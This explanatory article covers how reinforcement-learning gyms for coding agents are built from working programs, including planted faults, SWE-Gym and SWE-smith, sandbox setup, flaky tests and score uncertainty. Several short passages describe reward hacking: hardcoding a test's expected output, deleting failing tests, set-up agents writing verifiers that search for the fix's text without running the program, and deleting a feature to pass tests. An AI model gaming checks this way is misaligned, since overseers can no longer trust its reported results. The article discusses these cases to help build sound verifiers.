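# Training coding agents in reinforcement learning gyms built from working programs

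## Learning to program from examples and from practice

A coding agent is a language model that works on a software project over many steps, reading files, editing code, running commands, and using the results to choose its next step. Developers train such agents in two broad ways. They can show the model finished work, such as corrections that human programmers wrote, and adjust it until it tends to produce the same text. They can also have it practice by attempting tasks, and reinforce what it did in the successful attempts. This practice takes place in a gym, or environment, which consists of a program in a sandbox (an isolated computer where mistakes do no harm), a task statement, tools for acting on the program, and an automatic way to score the result.

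Working programs, meaning existing code that runs and passes its tests, are good material for gyms. A developer can break such a program or remove part of it, ask the agent to restore the behaviour, and run the tests to check the result. Nobody has to write a reference solution, because the original code is one. It is harder to say what an agent learns from this practice that it would not learn from good examples.

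### One wrong operator

The function below calculates the price of sending a parcel and comes with two tests. A parcel of up to 10 kilograms costs 5 euros, each further kilogram adds 2 euros, and express delivery doubles the total.

```python
def shipping_cost(weight, express):
    """Price in euros of a parcel; weight in kilograms."""
    if weight <= 0:
        raise ValueError("weight must be positive")
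    cost = 5
    if weight > 10:
        cost = cost + 2 * (weight - 10)
    if express:
        cost = cost * 2
    return cost

def test_light_parcel():
    assert shipping_cost(4, False) == 5

def test_heavy_parcel():
    assert shipping_cost(12, False) == 9
```

If the developer changes the minus sign in `weight - 10` to a plus, a 12-kilogram parcel costs 49 euros instead of 9, so the heavy-parcel test fails while the light-parcel test still passes. This one change creates a complete exercise. The heavy-parcel test is now a fail-to-pass test, which the altered program fails and a solution must pass. The light-parcel test is a pass-to-pass test, which must keep passing so that the agent does not break one thing while fixing another. The original line is the reference solution, which shows that the task can be solved and which the developer hides from the agent.

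In imitation, also known as supervised fine-tuning, the developer gives the model the broken function followed by the correct line, and adjusts the model so that it assigns a higher probability to each successive piece of that line. The developer doesn't run any tests, so a model that would have written `cost = 2 * weight - 15` gets no credit because the text is different, even though this line gives the right price for every heavy parcel. The text to imitate can also be a rollout, or trajectory, which records every action and its result in one complete attempt: open the file, run the tests, see 49 where 9 should be, find the sign, change it, run the tests again. Rollouts usually come from a teacher model, a stronger model whose rollouts the weaker one learns to reproduce.

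When learning from practice, by contrast, the model gets the broken function but no answer. A harness, the software around the model, carries its commands to the sandbox and brings back the output. The model is a policy, a rule that assigns probabilities to the possible next actions. It draws its actions at random from those probabilities, so eight attempts at the same task will usually differ. After each attempt the verifier, the tests and scripts that turn a finished attempt into a reward, gives 1 if both tests pass and 0 otherwise. If three attempts pass, reinforcement learning (RL) makes the actions in those three more likely. *Reward Engineering for Software Tasks*, a survey by Masud, Wasi and colleagues (2026), describes GRPO, one of the newer methods, which scores each attempt by comparing it with the group. Here the average reward is 0.375, so the three successes are above average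 and the five failures are below. If all eight had passed, or all eight had failed, no attempt would have differed from the average and the model would have learned nothing. The line `cost = 2 * weight - 15` passes both tests, so it earns the full reward.

Three passes in eight attempts is a solve rate of 37.5%. Pass@k is the chance that at least one of k attempts passes. If the attempts are independent, a solve rate of 37.5% gives a pass@2 of about 61% and a pass@8 of about 98%. Training can improve one figure without the other. For example, a model's solve rate may rise because it has become more reliable at tasks it could already solve on a lucky try, without learning to solve new ones.

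The reward is only as reliable as the tests. Unless the gym prevents it, an agent could insert a line that returns 9 whenever the weight is 12, or delete the failing test, and collect the same reward as for an honest repair. Earning the reward without doing the work it was meant to measure is called reward hacking. Training an agent to imitate human fixes creates no incentive to do this. But if a developer trains a student on every teacher rollout that passed the tests, including any that passed by a trick, the student will learn the trick.

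### Where the task comes from and how the model learns

In the parcel exercise, the developer can choose between training by imitation and training by reward, regardless of where the task came from. The wrong sign could have come from a script that swaps operators, a model that generates bugs, or a programmer's mistake preserved in the project's history.

The same gym can be used for learning from examples and for learning from practice. A developer can run a teacher model in it, use the verifier to discard attempts that fail the tests, and train a student on the rest. The developer can also fine-tune a model on its own successful attempts. This falls between the two methods, since the data come from practice but the training step is imitation. Reinforcement learning does not always require running a program. Masud and colleagues point to SWE-RL, which runs no tests and rewards a proposed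 change for its textual similarity to a reference.

The effects of the training tasks and the training method are easy to confuse. If an agent trained by reinforcement on freshly broken programs beats one trained by imitation on old bug fixes, the improvement might come from the new tasks, the reward, or both. A comparison can separate these effects only if it holds either the tasks or the training method fixed, and many published comparisons do not.

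### From planted errors to learned ones

Programmers planted errors in code long before there were language models to train. Around 1970 Gerald Weinberg, who wrote about the psychology of programming, proposed seeding programs with known errors to train and motivate the people who had to find them. Mutation testing used planted errors to judge a program's tests. A tool makes one small change to the program, such as replacing a plus with a minus, and runs the tests on the altered copy, known as a mutant. If no test fails, either the tests have a gap or the change did not affect what the program does.

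The parcel function has both cases. Replacing `weight <= 0` with `weight < 0` lets a weightless parcel through, and neither test covers that. Replacing `weight > 10` with `weight >= 10` changes nothing, because the surcharge on a parcel of exactly 10 kilograms is zero. A gym builder can use neither mutant, because an exercise needs a failing test.

DeMillo, Lipton and Sayward (1978), in *Hints on Test Data Selection*, gave the reason why such trivial changes might be worth making. Tests that uncover simple errors are in many cases also effective at uncovering much more complex ones. They called this the coupling effect. Budd, DeMillo and colleagues, in *Theoretical and Empirical Studies on Using Program Mutation*, added the assumption that a competent programmer's wrong program is close to a right one. The coupling effect is a claim about detecting errors, so it may not carry over to training.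 A test suite that catches small planted faults may well catch large ones too, but it does not follow that a model which has practised on small faults can repair large ones.

In 2021 two groups replaced the fixed list of changes with a model that learns what to break. *Self-Supervised Bug Detection and Repair* (Allamanis, Jackson-Flux and Brockschmidt, 2021) describes BugLab, which trains two models against each other. One model makes a small change to a function: a wrong variable, swapped arguments, a wrong operator or a wrong constant. The other tries to find the change and undo it. The first model learns to prefer changes that the second misses, so the exercises get harder as the second improves. The system doesn't need to run tests, because it has a record of the change to be undone. BugLab improved on baseline methods by up to 30% on 2,374 real bugs and found 19 unreported bugs in open-source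 packages, though around 98% of its alarms were false. When a single model both creates and solves the tasks, researchers call this self-play.

*Break-It-Fix-It* (Yasunaga and Liang, 2021) trains a model to repair code using errors that resemble the ones people make. A script that drops brackets at random drops them anywhere, but in the Python code collected for the paper, people dropped them about ten times as often in nested expressions as elsewhere. A model trained on the script's errors therefore trains on mistakes people rarely make. The paper instead trains a fixer and a breaker in a loop. The fixer tries to repair real broken code, and a parser or compiler checks which repairs worked. The breaker learns from those pairs of broken and repaired code to damage good code the way people do, and the fixer then trains on the results. On Python snippets with syntax errors, repair accuracy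 rose from 62.0% to 90.5%.

Nearly all of that gain in this experiment came from training the fixer on its own repairs of real broken code, keeping only those that an automatic check confirmed. A version of the loop that did this without the learned breaker reached 88.6%, and the breaker's realistic artificial mistakes added about two points. Yasunaga and Liang note that the breaker helps more where real broken code is scarce. The check was shallow, because code that parses can still compute the wrong price.

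### Rewards from running the code

Unlike those two systems, which did not run the repaired program, *CodeRL* (Le, Wang and colleagues, 2022) ran the programs its model wrote, on short programming problems. Le, Wang and colleagues argued against training only on problems paired with correct programs. In such training the model always continues correct text, but in use it continues its own, so an early mistake leaves it in a situation it never saw in training, and more errors follow. They also argued that resemblance to a reference program is a poor measure of whether a program works, and that the training ignored unit tests, which measure this directly. CodeRL treats the model as a policy and each piece of text it generates as an action, with a reward of −1 for a program that does not compile, −0.6 for one that crashes, −0.3 for one that fails a test and +1 for one that passes them all. On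 APPS, a hard problem set, the model solved a little over 2% of problems with one attempt and over 20% with a thousand, which is low by today's standards.

CodeRL trained on single finished programs, while *RLEF* (Gehring, Zheng and colleagues, 2024) rewarded a short conversation. The model writes a solution, receives the results of a few public tests, and may revise it, with up to three tries in all. The reward depends on a separate set of private tests, because the model could copy expected outputs from the public test feedback into its next answer. After this training, a model with 70 billion parameters (its adjustable numbers) solved 40.1% of competition problems, up from 27.5%.

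The experiment included a useful control, in which the same model had to produce three independent solutions with no feedback. Training raised its score there only from 26.2% to 30.3%, so most of the improvement came from using the test results. When the researchers substituted feedback from an unrelated problem, the trained model became much worse at repairing its errors. A smaller model of 8 billion parameters even got worse at independent solutions (11.8% to 9.7%) while improving with feedback (10.5% to 16.0%). This is fairly good evidence that practice can teach a model to respond to test results, a skill that a finished program does not show. It does not prove that only reward can teach this skill, because the comparison did not include a model trained to imitate good rollouts. The 70-billion-parameter model gained only about four points when allowed a hundred responses, and Gehring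 and colleagues took this as a sign that reinforcement learning had made its attempts less varied.

### SWE-Gym, and how to read a score

Competition problems require one short program written from scratch, whereas software maintenance mostly means changing a few lines among hundreds of thousands. SWE-bench Verified is a common measure of maintenance ability. It has 500 human-checked tasks from real GitHub issues (bug reports and feature requests), and the agent must edit the project so that the issue's tests pass and the required existing tests keep passing. SWE-bench Pro, from Deng, Da and colleagues (2025), is harder. It has 731 public tasks, 276 from private company code and 858 held back. It leaves out trivial edits, whereas 161 of the 500 Verified tasks need a change of only one or two lines.

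A score on either has a sampling error because it is estimated from a limited number of tasks. For a pass rate p on n tasks, the standard error is √(p(1−p)/n). At 50% on 500 tasks, that is 2.2 percentage points, and a 95% confidence interval extends about twice that far on each side. Deng and colleagues reported scores of 43.6% for Claude Sonnet 4.5 and 42.7% for Claude Sonnet 4 on the public tasks of SWE-bench Pro. This difference of seven tasks is too small to rank the two models, since the standard error of each score was 1.8 points. Smaller samples are common because each attempt costs money. For instance, *Evaluation-Free Recursive Self-Improvement for Coding Agents* (2026) uses 50 of the Verified tasks, 25 from each of two projects. At a 50% pass rate, the standard error there is 7 points, which doesn't account for how unrepresentative the two projects may be.

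*Training Software Engineering Agents and Verifiers with SWE-Gym* (Pan, Wang and colleagues, 2024) introduces a gym for the same sort of work. Its 2,438 tasks come from the history of 11 Python projects, none of which appears in SWE-bench. An average task has 10 fail-to-pass tests in a suite of about 760. Getting old versions of the projects to run took about 200 hours of human labour and 10,000 processor-core hours. The group kept only tasks where the human-written fix increased the number of passing tests.

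The gym was used mainly for imitation. Two teacher models, GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, attempted tasks and produced 491 rollouts that passed the tests, each about 19 turns long. Training on these rollouts raised an open 32-billion-parameter model's score on SWE-bench Verified from 7.0% to 20.6%, a gain far larger than sampling error. The model also got stuck in loops less often, on 24% of the tasks compared with 29% before training. Avoiding loops is a working habit, and a collection of finished fixes contains no examples of it. Performance was still rising when the rollouts ran out, which suggests that it was limited by the number of rollouts rather than the number of tasks.

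The group then added the model's own successes to the training data. Six attempts at each task gave 868 passing rollouts, and the group trained the original model afresh on these and the teachers' 491. On SWE-bench Lite, a 300-task subset of SWE-bench, the score fell from 15.3% to 8.7% (46 tasks to 26). Assuming the two runs are independent, that drop is about two and a half times its standard error, so it is probably real. With a different harness, which led the model through fixed stages, two rounds of the same procedure raised a 7-billion-parameter model's score from 7.0% to 10.0% and the 32-billion-parameter model's from 19.0% to 19.7%, a gain of two tasks for the larger model.

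This result is only weak evidence against reinforcement learning, because fine-tuning on successes discards every failure, so the model never learns which actions to avoid. It also favours easy tasks, which supply most of the successes. Pan and colleagues suspected that a proper reinforcement method or a stronger starting model would do better. Repeated attempts also produced more successes that reinforcement learning could use. The teacher-trained model solved 20.6% of the Verified tasks in one attempt, but 37.8% in at least one of eight and 42.8% in at least one of sixteen.

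The other limit was the supply of tasks. The 11 projects, all in Python, took two hundred hours of labour, an approach that does not scale well, and Pan and colleagues called automatic construction of environments a critical next step. *R2E-Gym* (2025) took that step with synthetic tasks, and its agent reached 51% on SWE-bench Verified with the help of a procedure that selects among several attempts. Other builders started from a working program and either planted faults in it, as SWE-smith does, or deleted whole features for the agent to rebuild.

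## Choosing programs and making them run

The parcel function runs on any computer with Python, but a real program usually needs particular versions of its language and of many libraries. A gym builder has to reproduce all of these before making any exercises. How often the builder must do this depends on where the tasks come from. Tasks based on old bugs require the project as it stood before each fix, whereas a builder who plants faults can get one version running and reuse it for hundreds of tasks. SWE-smith does this with a single image (a saved file system) per repository.

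### What makes a program usable

A usable program installs and runs without outside services such as a live database, because correct solutions would fail whenever the service was down. Its tests must give the same result each time. They should also finish quickly, since they run after every attempt. If a training step has 16 tasks with eight attempts at each, a ten-minute test suite uses about 21 machine-hours per step.

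A program's licence must allow its use in a gym. *SWE-rebench V2* (Badertdinov, Nekrashevich and colleagues, 2026) takes tasks only from repositories with permissive licences, which let others reuse and redistribute the code with few restrictions.

The program should also be absent from the benchmarks later used to test the agent. SWE-Gym shares no projects with SWE-bench, but larger collections apply a narrower filter. *daVinci-Env* (Fu, Wu and colleagues, 2026) removed individual tasks that appear in SWE-bench Verified, and *SWE-Universe* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) removed overlapping pull requests (proposed changes to a project, submitted for review). This keeps the test tasks out of training, but the agent may still practise on the same projects, and familiarity with their layout could raise its score without making it any better with unfamiliar code.

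Builders also use popularity as a rough sign of quality. Fu and colleagues required five stars on GitHub, while *MEnvAgent* (Guo, Wu and colleagues, 2026) required 1,000. For the most common languages, Badertdinov and colleagues required 25 stars and 15 closed issues, which kept about 20% of the repositories but 80% of the tasks.

### Setting up a program, step by step

The builder first fixes the project at one commit (a saved state of the project) and chooses a matching version of the programming language. Badertdinov and colleagues prepare base images for this purpose, which container software such as Docker can use to start any number of identical sandboxes. They have separate images for Java 11, 17 and 21 because old projects often fail on newer versions.

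Next, a set-up agent reads the project's installation notes, tries to install the dependencies they list, reads the error messages and tries again. In an example from Guo and colleagues, the agent ran a new test for Home Assistant, a home-automation program, in an environment left over from an earlier task. The test crashed because the package `pyrainbird` was missing. The agent added one command to install it, and the tests passed.

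The agent must then find the command that runs the tests. In compiled languages such as C++, that command has to rebuild the program first. Otherwise the tests would run the old version, without the agent's latest changes.

The tests output a long log, which the gym has to turn into a list of tests and outcomes. Badertdinov and colleagues had a model write a small parser for each project, and they used structured reports where they could, because some Scala tools print test names differently from run to run. In SWE-Universe, Chen and colleagues avoided parsing by using only their script's exit code, which is zero if everything passed. This works in any language, but the exit code doesn't show which tests failed, so a builder can't use it to separate fail-to-pass from pass-to-pass tests or to find one unreliable test in a suite.

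Finally, the builder repeats the whole procedure in a fresh container, with every dependency already in the image so that the tests download nothing. *MindForge* (Chen, Chawa and colleagues, 2026) runs this check in a sandbox that the set-up agent cannot access. It also requires a written recipe that builds the environment from a clean image, since a snapshot of the agent's own container may work only because of an unrecorded step. Even a validated environment can fail on other machines. When Fu and colleagues reran an earlier collection of 21,300 tasks on their own machines, the reference solution no longer ran successfully in about 2,500 of the environments.

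A task made from an old bug usually requires a verifier that fails before the human fix and passes after it. Set-up agents sometimes meet this requirement with a script that searches the source files for the text of the fix and never runs the program. On a benchmark of 320 pull requests for SWE-Universe, Claude Opus 4.5 met the requirement in 85.0% of cases, but in only 77.8% once Chen and colleagues rejected such scripts.

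### How often automatic set-up works, and what it costs

Published success rates differ widely, partly because the studies count different things. Badertdinov and colleagues tested their set-up agent on 103 projects in ten languages and counted a success only if its fail-to-pass tests exactly matched those from a human-written set-up. One try succeeded 27.1% of the time, and at least one of ten tries succeeded for 62.7% of the projects. The SWE-Universe group accepted any script that distinguished the broken program from the fixed one by running code, and let the agent write its own test where the existing ones were hard to start. With a model trained for the job, they succeeded on 75.9% of about a million pull requests. Both studies also tested a general model, Qwen3-Coder-480B, which succeeded on 48.8% of the SWE-Universe benchmark and 27.1% of Badertdinov and colleagues' stricter one.

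Reacting to errors makes a large difference. When the same model followed a fixed sequence of steps in the stricter study, it succeeded 12.1% of the time, and ten tries raised that only to 15.7%. At full scale, Badertdinov and colleagues allowed one try per repository to save money, and about one repository in five worked. They began with 29.5 million pull requests and finished with 32,079 tasks.

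MEnvAgent divides the work among several agents that plan the installation, carry it out and diagnose what went wrong. Where possible, it adapts an environment that already works for the same project. Guo and colleagues tested it on 1,000 tasks, 100 in each of ten languages. For 49.0% of the tasks, it produced an environment in which the tests passed on the corrected program, and for 38.4% the tests also failed without the correction. SWE-Factory, an earlier system, achieved 38.0% and 29.8%, and took about 104 minutes per task compared with 60 for MEnvAgent. A builder who intends to plant new faults needs only a working program with passing tests, so that builder can expect a success rate closer to 49.0% than to 38.4%.

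A good part of MEnvAgent's advantage comes from reusing environments. In a Python experiment with ten tasks per project, tests passed for 59.0% of tasks with reuse and 40.5% without it. The programming language matters even more. With Gemini 3 Flash as the underlying model, tests passed for 66% of Python tasks and 26% of C++ tasks.

Model fees for MEnvAgent were $0.07 to $0.57 per task, depending on the language and the model, but this excludes the cost of the machines. Fu and colleagues kept 64 machines busy for about two weeks to produce 45,320 working Python environments. Their fuller figure works out to about $20 per environment, or $891,000 in total, which is expensive for a university group.

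A builder who wants tasks from one particular repository can use Hugging Face's *Repo2RLEnv*, which offers nine ways of making them, including mining old changes and inserting bugs. A model works in a fresh container until the program builds and the test runner can find the tests, and the tool stores the result for every later task on that version. This setup doesn't require the tests to pass, so the builder still has to check that they do. All nine methods work for Python, and five work for JavaScript (Node), Go and Rust. The project page describes version 0.8 as experimental and gives no success rates. It also advertises a language-model quality check for every task, but lists that check as a feature planned for version 0.9.

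### Storing and starting the sandboxes

Sharing images between tasks saves a great deal of storage. SWE-Gym, which has a separate image for each task, needs about 6 terabytes for 2,400 tasks, while SWE-smith's shared images take up 295 gigabytes for 50,000 tasks.

*SWE-MiniSandbox* (Yuan, Wu and colleagues, 2026) replaces containers with a Linux mount namespace, which gives a process its own view of the disk, and `chroot`, which confines the process to one directory. So each sandbox needs only the project and a compressed folder of Python packages, usually about 100 megabytes. Storage for SWE-smith fell to 13.5 gigabytes, and the time to prepare a sandbox fell from 89 seconds to about 23.

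Training results were about the same with light sandboxes as with containers. For example, reinforcement learning raised a 7-billion-parameter model's score on SWE-bench Verified from 13.4% to 16.8% with light sandboxes and to 16.4% with containers, a difference of two tasks. The light sandboxes' speed advantage depends on the load. With 256 sandboxes on one machine, preparation took almost as long as with containers, and complete attempts took longer (551 seconds compared with 431). Spreading the same load over two machines restored the advantage.

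The method works only on Linux, and its weaker isolation makes it a poor choice for code that might be malicious. It also limits which tasks can be used. Yuan and colleagues trained only on the SWE-smith tasks that worked with the default installation commands, which were about 20,000 of the 50,000.

### Tests that fail by chance

A flaky test passes on some runs and fails on others even though the code hasn't changed. Suppose a suite has 200 tests, and each fails by chance once in 10,000 runs, independently of the others. A correct solution passes the whole suite with probability 0.9999²⁰⁰, or 98.0%, so the verifier rejects about 2% of correct solutions. This error rate rises to 7.3% for 760 tests, the average suite size in SWE-Gym, and to 18% for 2,000.

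In reinforcement learning, such errors can train the model against correct solutions. If all eight attempts at a task are correct, GRPO should leave the model unchanged. With the 200-test suite, however, there is a 15% chance that at least one of the eight will fail by accident, and training then makes a correct solution less likely.

A builder can detect flaky tests by running the suite repeatedly on the unaltered program, since every failure is then false. Ten runs of the 200-test suite have an 18% chance of showing at least one failure, 100 runs have an 86% chance, and 150 runs have a 95% chance. Whether the builder can fix the problem depends on how the failures are spread across the tests. If all 200 tests are equally flaky, deleting the one that happened to fail hardly helps. If one test fails in 2% of runs and the others never fail, the overall error is the same, but 100 runs will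 probably reveal that test, and deleting it solves the problem.

Real flakiness is closer to the second case. *FlaPy* (2023) describes a tool for finding flaky tests and a trial on a random sample of Python projects. The researchers ran each suite 100 times in its usual order and 100 times in random order. They found 2,460 flaky tests among roughly 1.5 million, spread across 396 of the 10,924 projects that had tests. Of the flaky tests, 1,878 depended on the order the tests ran in, for instance because one test left something behind that another needed. If a gym always uses the same order, most such failures won't show up when the verifier runs the tests. But the agent often runs a few tests on their own while it works, and may see one fail for reasons unrelated to its edit.

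The trial used about 20,500 hours of computing, so gym builders generally run each test far fewer times. If a test fails one time in ten, it will still pass both times in two runs 81% of the time.

### Pooled collections

Several groups have published their environments, and the company Prime Intellect has gathered many of them behind one interface. Its July 2026 announcement, *Scaling Agentic RL*, lists about 365,000 tasks and 135,000 ready-made images. About 198,000 of the tasks are software engineering, and most of the rest are web searches. SWE-smith, whose faults are planted, supplies 83,519 of the software tasks.

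Prime Intellect rechecked several of the collections in fresh sandboxes. To keep a task, the company required its tests to fail on the unedited program and pass with the reference solution. It retried failures up to ten times to tell flaky tasks from broken ones, and in some collections required a second independent pass. It kept 4,522 of 4,578 tasks in R2E-Gym and 17,202 of 20,181 in Scale-SWE, but only 2,232 of 4,703 in Multi-SWE and 6,275 of 32,079 in SWE-rebench V2. Part of the SWE-rebench V2 loss came from discarding whole languages whose images no longer worked, so the loss doesn't show how many of the original tasks were badly made.

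The headline total still includes all 32,079 of those tasks, and some collections have not yet gone through the checks, so the number of tasks that can give a reliable reward is well below 365,000. The pool also contains SWE-bench Verified and SWE-bench Pro, so anyone who plans to use them for evaluation has to keep them out of training.

### Software that agents never practise on

Each of these filters removes some kinds of software more than others. The requirement for tests removes the most. In the *FlaPy* sample, 59% of the 26,451 projects that the researchers could download had no tests. An agent trained in gyms built this way gets little practice with neglected code, where a programmer has to work out what the program should do before changing it.

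Badertdinov and colleagues accept only projects that fit in a single container, which excludes systems made of several cooperating services or dependent on an external database. Guo and colleagues found C++ projects hard to set up because builds ran out of memory, used unusual build tools, or needed gigabytes of robotics and graphics libraries. Of the 3,005 tasks in their final training collection, 47 are in C or C++. Graphical programs are hard to include because a test can confirm that clicking a button calls the right function but seldom shows whether the window looks right.

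A gym can include programs that control hardware if their tests simulate the device. The `pyrainbird` package in the Home Assistant example communicates with garden sprinkler controllers, and the tests passed in a container with no sprinkler attached. An agent can learn from such a task to write code that works with the simulated device, but it never has to deal with a device that responds late or not at all.

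Even within a program that qualifies, removing flaky tests also removes practice on the code they cover. Most of the 56 tasks that Prime Intellect dropped from R2E-Gym had tests sensitive to timing or the network, and they came from aiohttp and Tornado, two libraries for network programming. Concurrency and unreliable connections often cause real bugs, and they also make tests flaky. SWE-bench Verified is unlikely to reveal these gaps, because its tasks come from 12 Python projects that had to meet much the same conditions.

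## Breaking working code to create repair tasks

Once a program runs and its tests pass, a builder can break it. *SWE-smith* (Yang, Lieret and colleagues, 2025) brought together four ways to do this: editing code by fixed rules, having a model write a faulty function, reversing a past change, and combining several faults. *BugPilot* (Sonwane, White and colleagues, 2025) added another, in which an agent accidentally breaks something while trying to add a feature. All five methods work on the parcel function.

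### Ways to plant a fault

A rule-based edit needs no model. A parser turns the source code into a syntax tree, where every `if`, loop and calculation is a separate branch. A script picks a branch that fits its rule, changes or deletes it, and turns the tree back into code. SWE-smith has 13 rules. Some swap the two halves of an if/else, shuffle lines, change an operator or shift a constant by one, and others delete a loop, a condition or an error handler. Here the script has deleted the surcharge for heavy parcels:

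```python
    cost = 5
    if express:
        cost = cost * 2
    return cost
```

A 12-kilogram parcel now costs 5 euros instead of 9, so the heavy-parcel test fails.

The builder can also ask a model to plant the fault. SWE-smith's prompt suggests three kinds of mistake, drawn at random from a list of nine, and forbids comments that would give the spot away. The model might forget to add the surcharge to the basic price, which makes the same parcel cost 4 euros:

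```python
    if weight > 10:
        cost = 2 * (weight - 10)
```

Alternatively, the builder deletes the body of the function and asks a model to write it again from its name, its docstring (the description at the top) and the rest of the file. The model is trying to get it right, so any fault is a genuine mistake:

```python
def shipping_cost(weight, express):
    """Price in euros of a parcel; weight in kilograms."""
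    if weight <= 0:
        raise ValueError("weight must be positive")
    cost = 5 + 2 * max(0, weight - 5)
    return cost * 2 if express else cost
```

The docstring doesn't mention the 10-kilogram limit. The model guessed 5, and the parcel costs 19 euros.

*SWE-Synth* (Pham, Phan and colleagues, 2025) built a collection from rewrites of this kind. In one example, a model rewrote a class that encodes and decodes text in pydantic, a library for checking data. Two of the versions contained mistakes that programmers also make. One left out the error handling for invalid input, and the other called `b64encode` instead of the original `encodebytes`, a similar function with slightly different output.

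A project's history is another source of faults, because it records mistakes that someone has since corrected. Suppose a programmer once made this change to the parcel function:

```diff
-        cost = cost + 2 * weight
+        cost = cost + 2 * (weight - 10)
```

Undoing the fix brings back the old fault, and the parcel costs 29 euros again. Version-control software can reverse a change automatically, but this usually fails on old changes because the surrounding code has since changed. SWE-smith therefore gives a model the old change and the current file, and asks it to rewrite the file without the change. Yang and colleagues tried this on 100 SWE-bench tasks from the web framework Django. They recovered 92, and in 84 of those exactly the same tests failed as in the original task. All the tasks run on one recent version of the project. In *SWE-Lego*, Tao, Chen and colleagues (2026) judged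 the resulting tasks to be lower in quality than the original changes, and collected the originals instead.

To make a task that needs several repairs, SWE-smith merges faults that already work as tasks on their own. They come from different functions in one file, or from files in the same directory. If the parcel file also had a function for delivery times, the result might be:

```python
    if weight > 10:
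        cost = cost + 2 * (weight + 10)   # was: weight - 10

def delivery_days(express):
    return 3 if express else 1            # was: 1 if express else 3
```

(The comments are for the reader and would not be shown to the agent.) The agent has to fix both functions, but the faults are unrelated, so this is closer to two small repairs than one large one.

BugPilot's accidental faults come from an agent that has instructions to invent a feature and add it without disturbing anything that works. Suppose it lets customers give weights in pounds:

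```python
def shipping_cost(weight, express, unit="lb"):
    if unit == "lb":
        weight = weight * 0.45
```

The rest of the function stays the same. Existing code calls it without naming a unit, so the function now treats kilograms as pounds and charges 5 euros for the 12-kilogram parcel. If no test fails, the agent keeps changing the code until one does. The original program still serves as the reference solution, but it lacks the new feature. Because the tests were written before the feature was added, an agent attempting the repair could pass them by deleting the feature instead of fixing it.

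### Why the tests decide which edits count

None of these methods reliably produces a usable fault. The builder therefore applies each candidate edit to a fresh copy of the program, runs the tests, and keeps the edit only if at least one test that used to pass now fails. As in mutation testing, some edits change behavior that the tests don't check, and others don't change the program's behavior at all. The tests would still pass after either kind of edit, so the verifier would give full reward to an agent that did nothing.

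The same test run sorts the tests into fail-to-pass and pass-to-pass, so nobody has to read the code or write a new test. Yang and colleagues also discard any edit that makes the tests run for more than two minutes.

This filter removes edits that cannot serve as exercises, but the edits that pass are not necessarily good exercises. An edit that stops the whole program from loading breaks every test and therefore passes, which is why SWE-smith's prompts forbid syntax errors. Edits to well-tested code are also more likely to pass, so Pham and colleagues tried choosing functions in proportion to the number of tests that run them. Their model solved 12.3% of SWE-bench Lite after training on the resulting tasks, compared with 12.0% after training on tasks made from randomly chosen functions, a difference of one task.

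### SWE-smith: 50,000 tasks from 128 repositories

SWE-smith came out in April 2025 and appeared at NeurIPS, a machine-learning conference, later that year. Yang and colleagues started from the 5,000 most downloaded Python packages, then dropped those with fewer than 1,000 GitHub stars and the 12 projects in SWE-bench. An agent installed each program, and one of the researchers checked the result, requiring more than 80% of the tests to pass. Setting up 128 repositories this way took about 20 hours of human work, a tenth of what SWE-Gym's 11 projects had needed.

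The group generated 100,074 candidate edits, and 50,137 of them broke a test. The yield (the share of candidates that survive) varied a good deal between methods:

- Combined faults had a yield of 97%, because every part had already broken a test on its own.
- Faults that a model planted on request had a yield of 56% and supplied 17,887 tasks, more than any other method.
- Rule-based edits had a yield of 40%. Swapping the halves of an if/else worked 49% of the time, but shuffling the methods of a class worked only 2% of the time, since Python rarely cares about their order.
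- Rewrites from the docstring had a yield of 35%.
- Reversed changes had a yield of 34%. (The paper also gives 13% in one place, but 2,344 tasks from 6,934 candidates is 34%.)

Rule-based and combined faults incur no model fees. For the other types, the paper gives the cost per candidate. Dividing that by the yield gives the cost per usable fault, which is about 0.7 cents for one planted on request, 11 cents for a rewrite and 16 cents for a reversed change. A model-written task description adds about 2.5 cents. A set of 1,000 usable rewrite tasks would cost about $138; Yang and colleagues' estimate of $65 is for 1,000 candidates. The whole collection cost about $1,360, which covers descriptions for only 10,000 of the tasks.

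To find out which faults are best for training, the group took 1,000 tasks of each type and had a teacher model, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, attempt them. They then trained a separate 7-billion-parameter student on 507 successful rollouts from each set. On SWE-bench Verified, the students solved 9.2% of tasks after training on reversed changes, 8.8% after rewrites, and 8.6% after rule-based edits. These three scores are indistinguishable, since each has a margin of error of nearly two points. The student trained on faults planted on request solved only 5.7%. The small size of those faults can't be the whole reason, because they typically span three lines and the rule-based edits only five.

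Harder tasks did not train better students. The group used a model to rate difficulty and built four sets of 500 rollouts, from mostly easy to mostly hard. Students trained on these sets scored 12.4%, 10.8%, 13.6% and 12.2%, respectively, which shows no trend. Difficulty still matters for GRPO, which needs tasks that the model being trained solves only some of the time.

Drawing rollouts from more repositories did help. With the total fixed at 700 rollouts, scores rose with each step from 4 to 25, 50 and then 100 repositories, though by less each time. A model may also benefit from specialising. After extra training on 700 rollouts from SymPy, a library for symbolic mathematics, the group's main model went from 33.3% to 42.4% on later SymPy tasks, but there were only 22 such tasks, so this is a hint at most.

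That main model has 32 billion parameters and learned entirely by imitation. Claude 3.7 Sonnet made 17,906 attempts at 8,686 of the tasks, and 36% passed. Yang and colleagues kept at most three passing attempts per task and fine-tuned the model on the resulting 5,016. Only 11 of these came from faults planted on request, although such faults make up more than a third of the collection. Because the team did no reinforcement learning, their result shows that planted faults can supply good attempts to imitate, but not how well they work as reinforcement learning tasks.

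The student solved 40.2% of SWE-bench Verified, 33.4 percentage points more than before training. In April 2025 that was the best result for an open model of its size, though its teacher solved 58.2%. The best models now score much higher. *SWE-at-Scale* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2026, not the SWE-Universe group) tested three newer models that solved between 92% and 97%.

In more than a quarter of its attempts, the student repeated the same kind of command at least ten times in a row, usually paging through a file instead of searching it. The teacher did so in fewer than 4% of its attempts. Attempts with ten such repeats failed 89% of the time.

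### The same rules in JavaScript

SWE-smith's rules depend on Python's own parser, so other languages need new rules. In January 2026 the SWE-bench team released 14 rules for JavaScript and applied them to 74 repositories. Of 35,697 candidates, 6,099 (17%) became valid tasks.

That figure understates how well the rules work. Forty of the repositories produced no tasks, mostly because the tool could not read their test results or had too few candidates to be worth checking. In the other 34 repositories, 31% of candidates were valid, not far below the 40% for Python. The best source was mathjs, a mathematics library with thorough tests, where 63% of candidates were valid. Flipping an operator, such as `<` to `>=`, produced the most tasks. Swapping the two sides of an operator had the lowest success rate, as expected, because a swap such as `a + b` to `b + a` doesn't change the result.

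The release creates artificial faults only through rule-based edits, and the team left model-written faults and training experiments for later. They also included 1,000 tasks from real JavaScript and TypeScript changes because rules can't always imitate a fix that spans several files.

### Are planted faults too small and too local?

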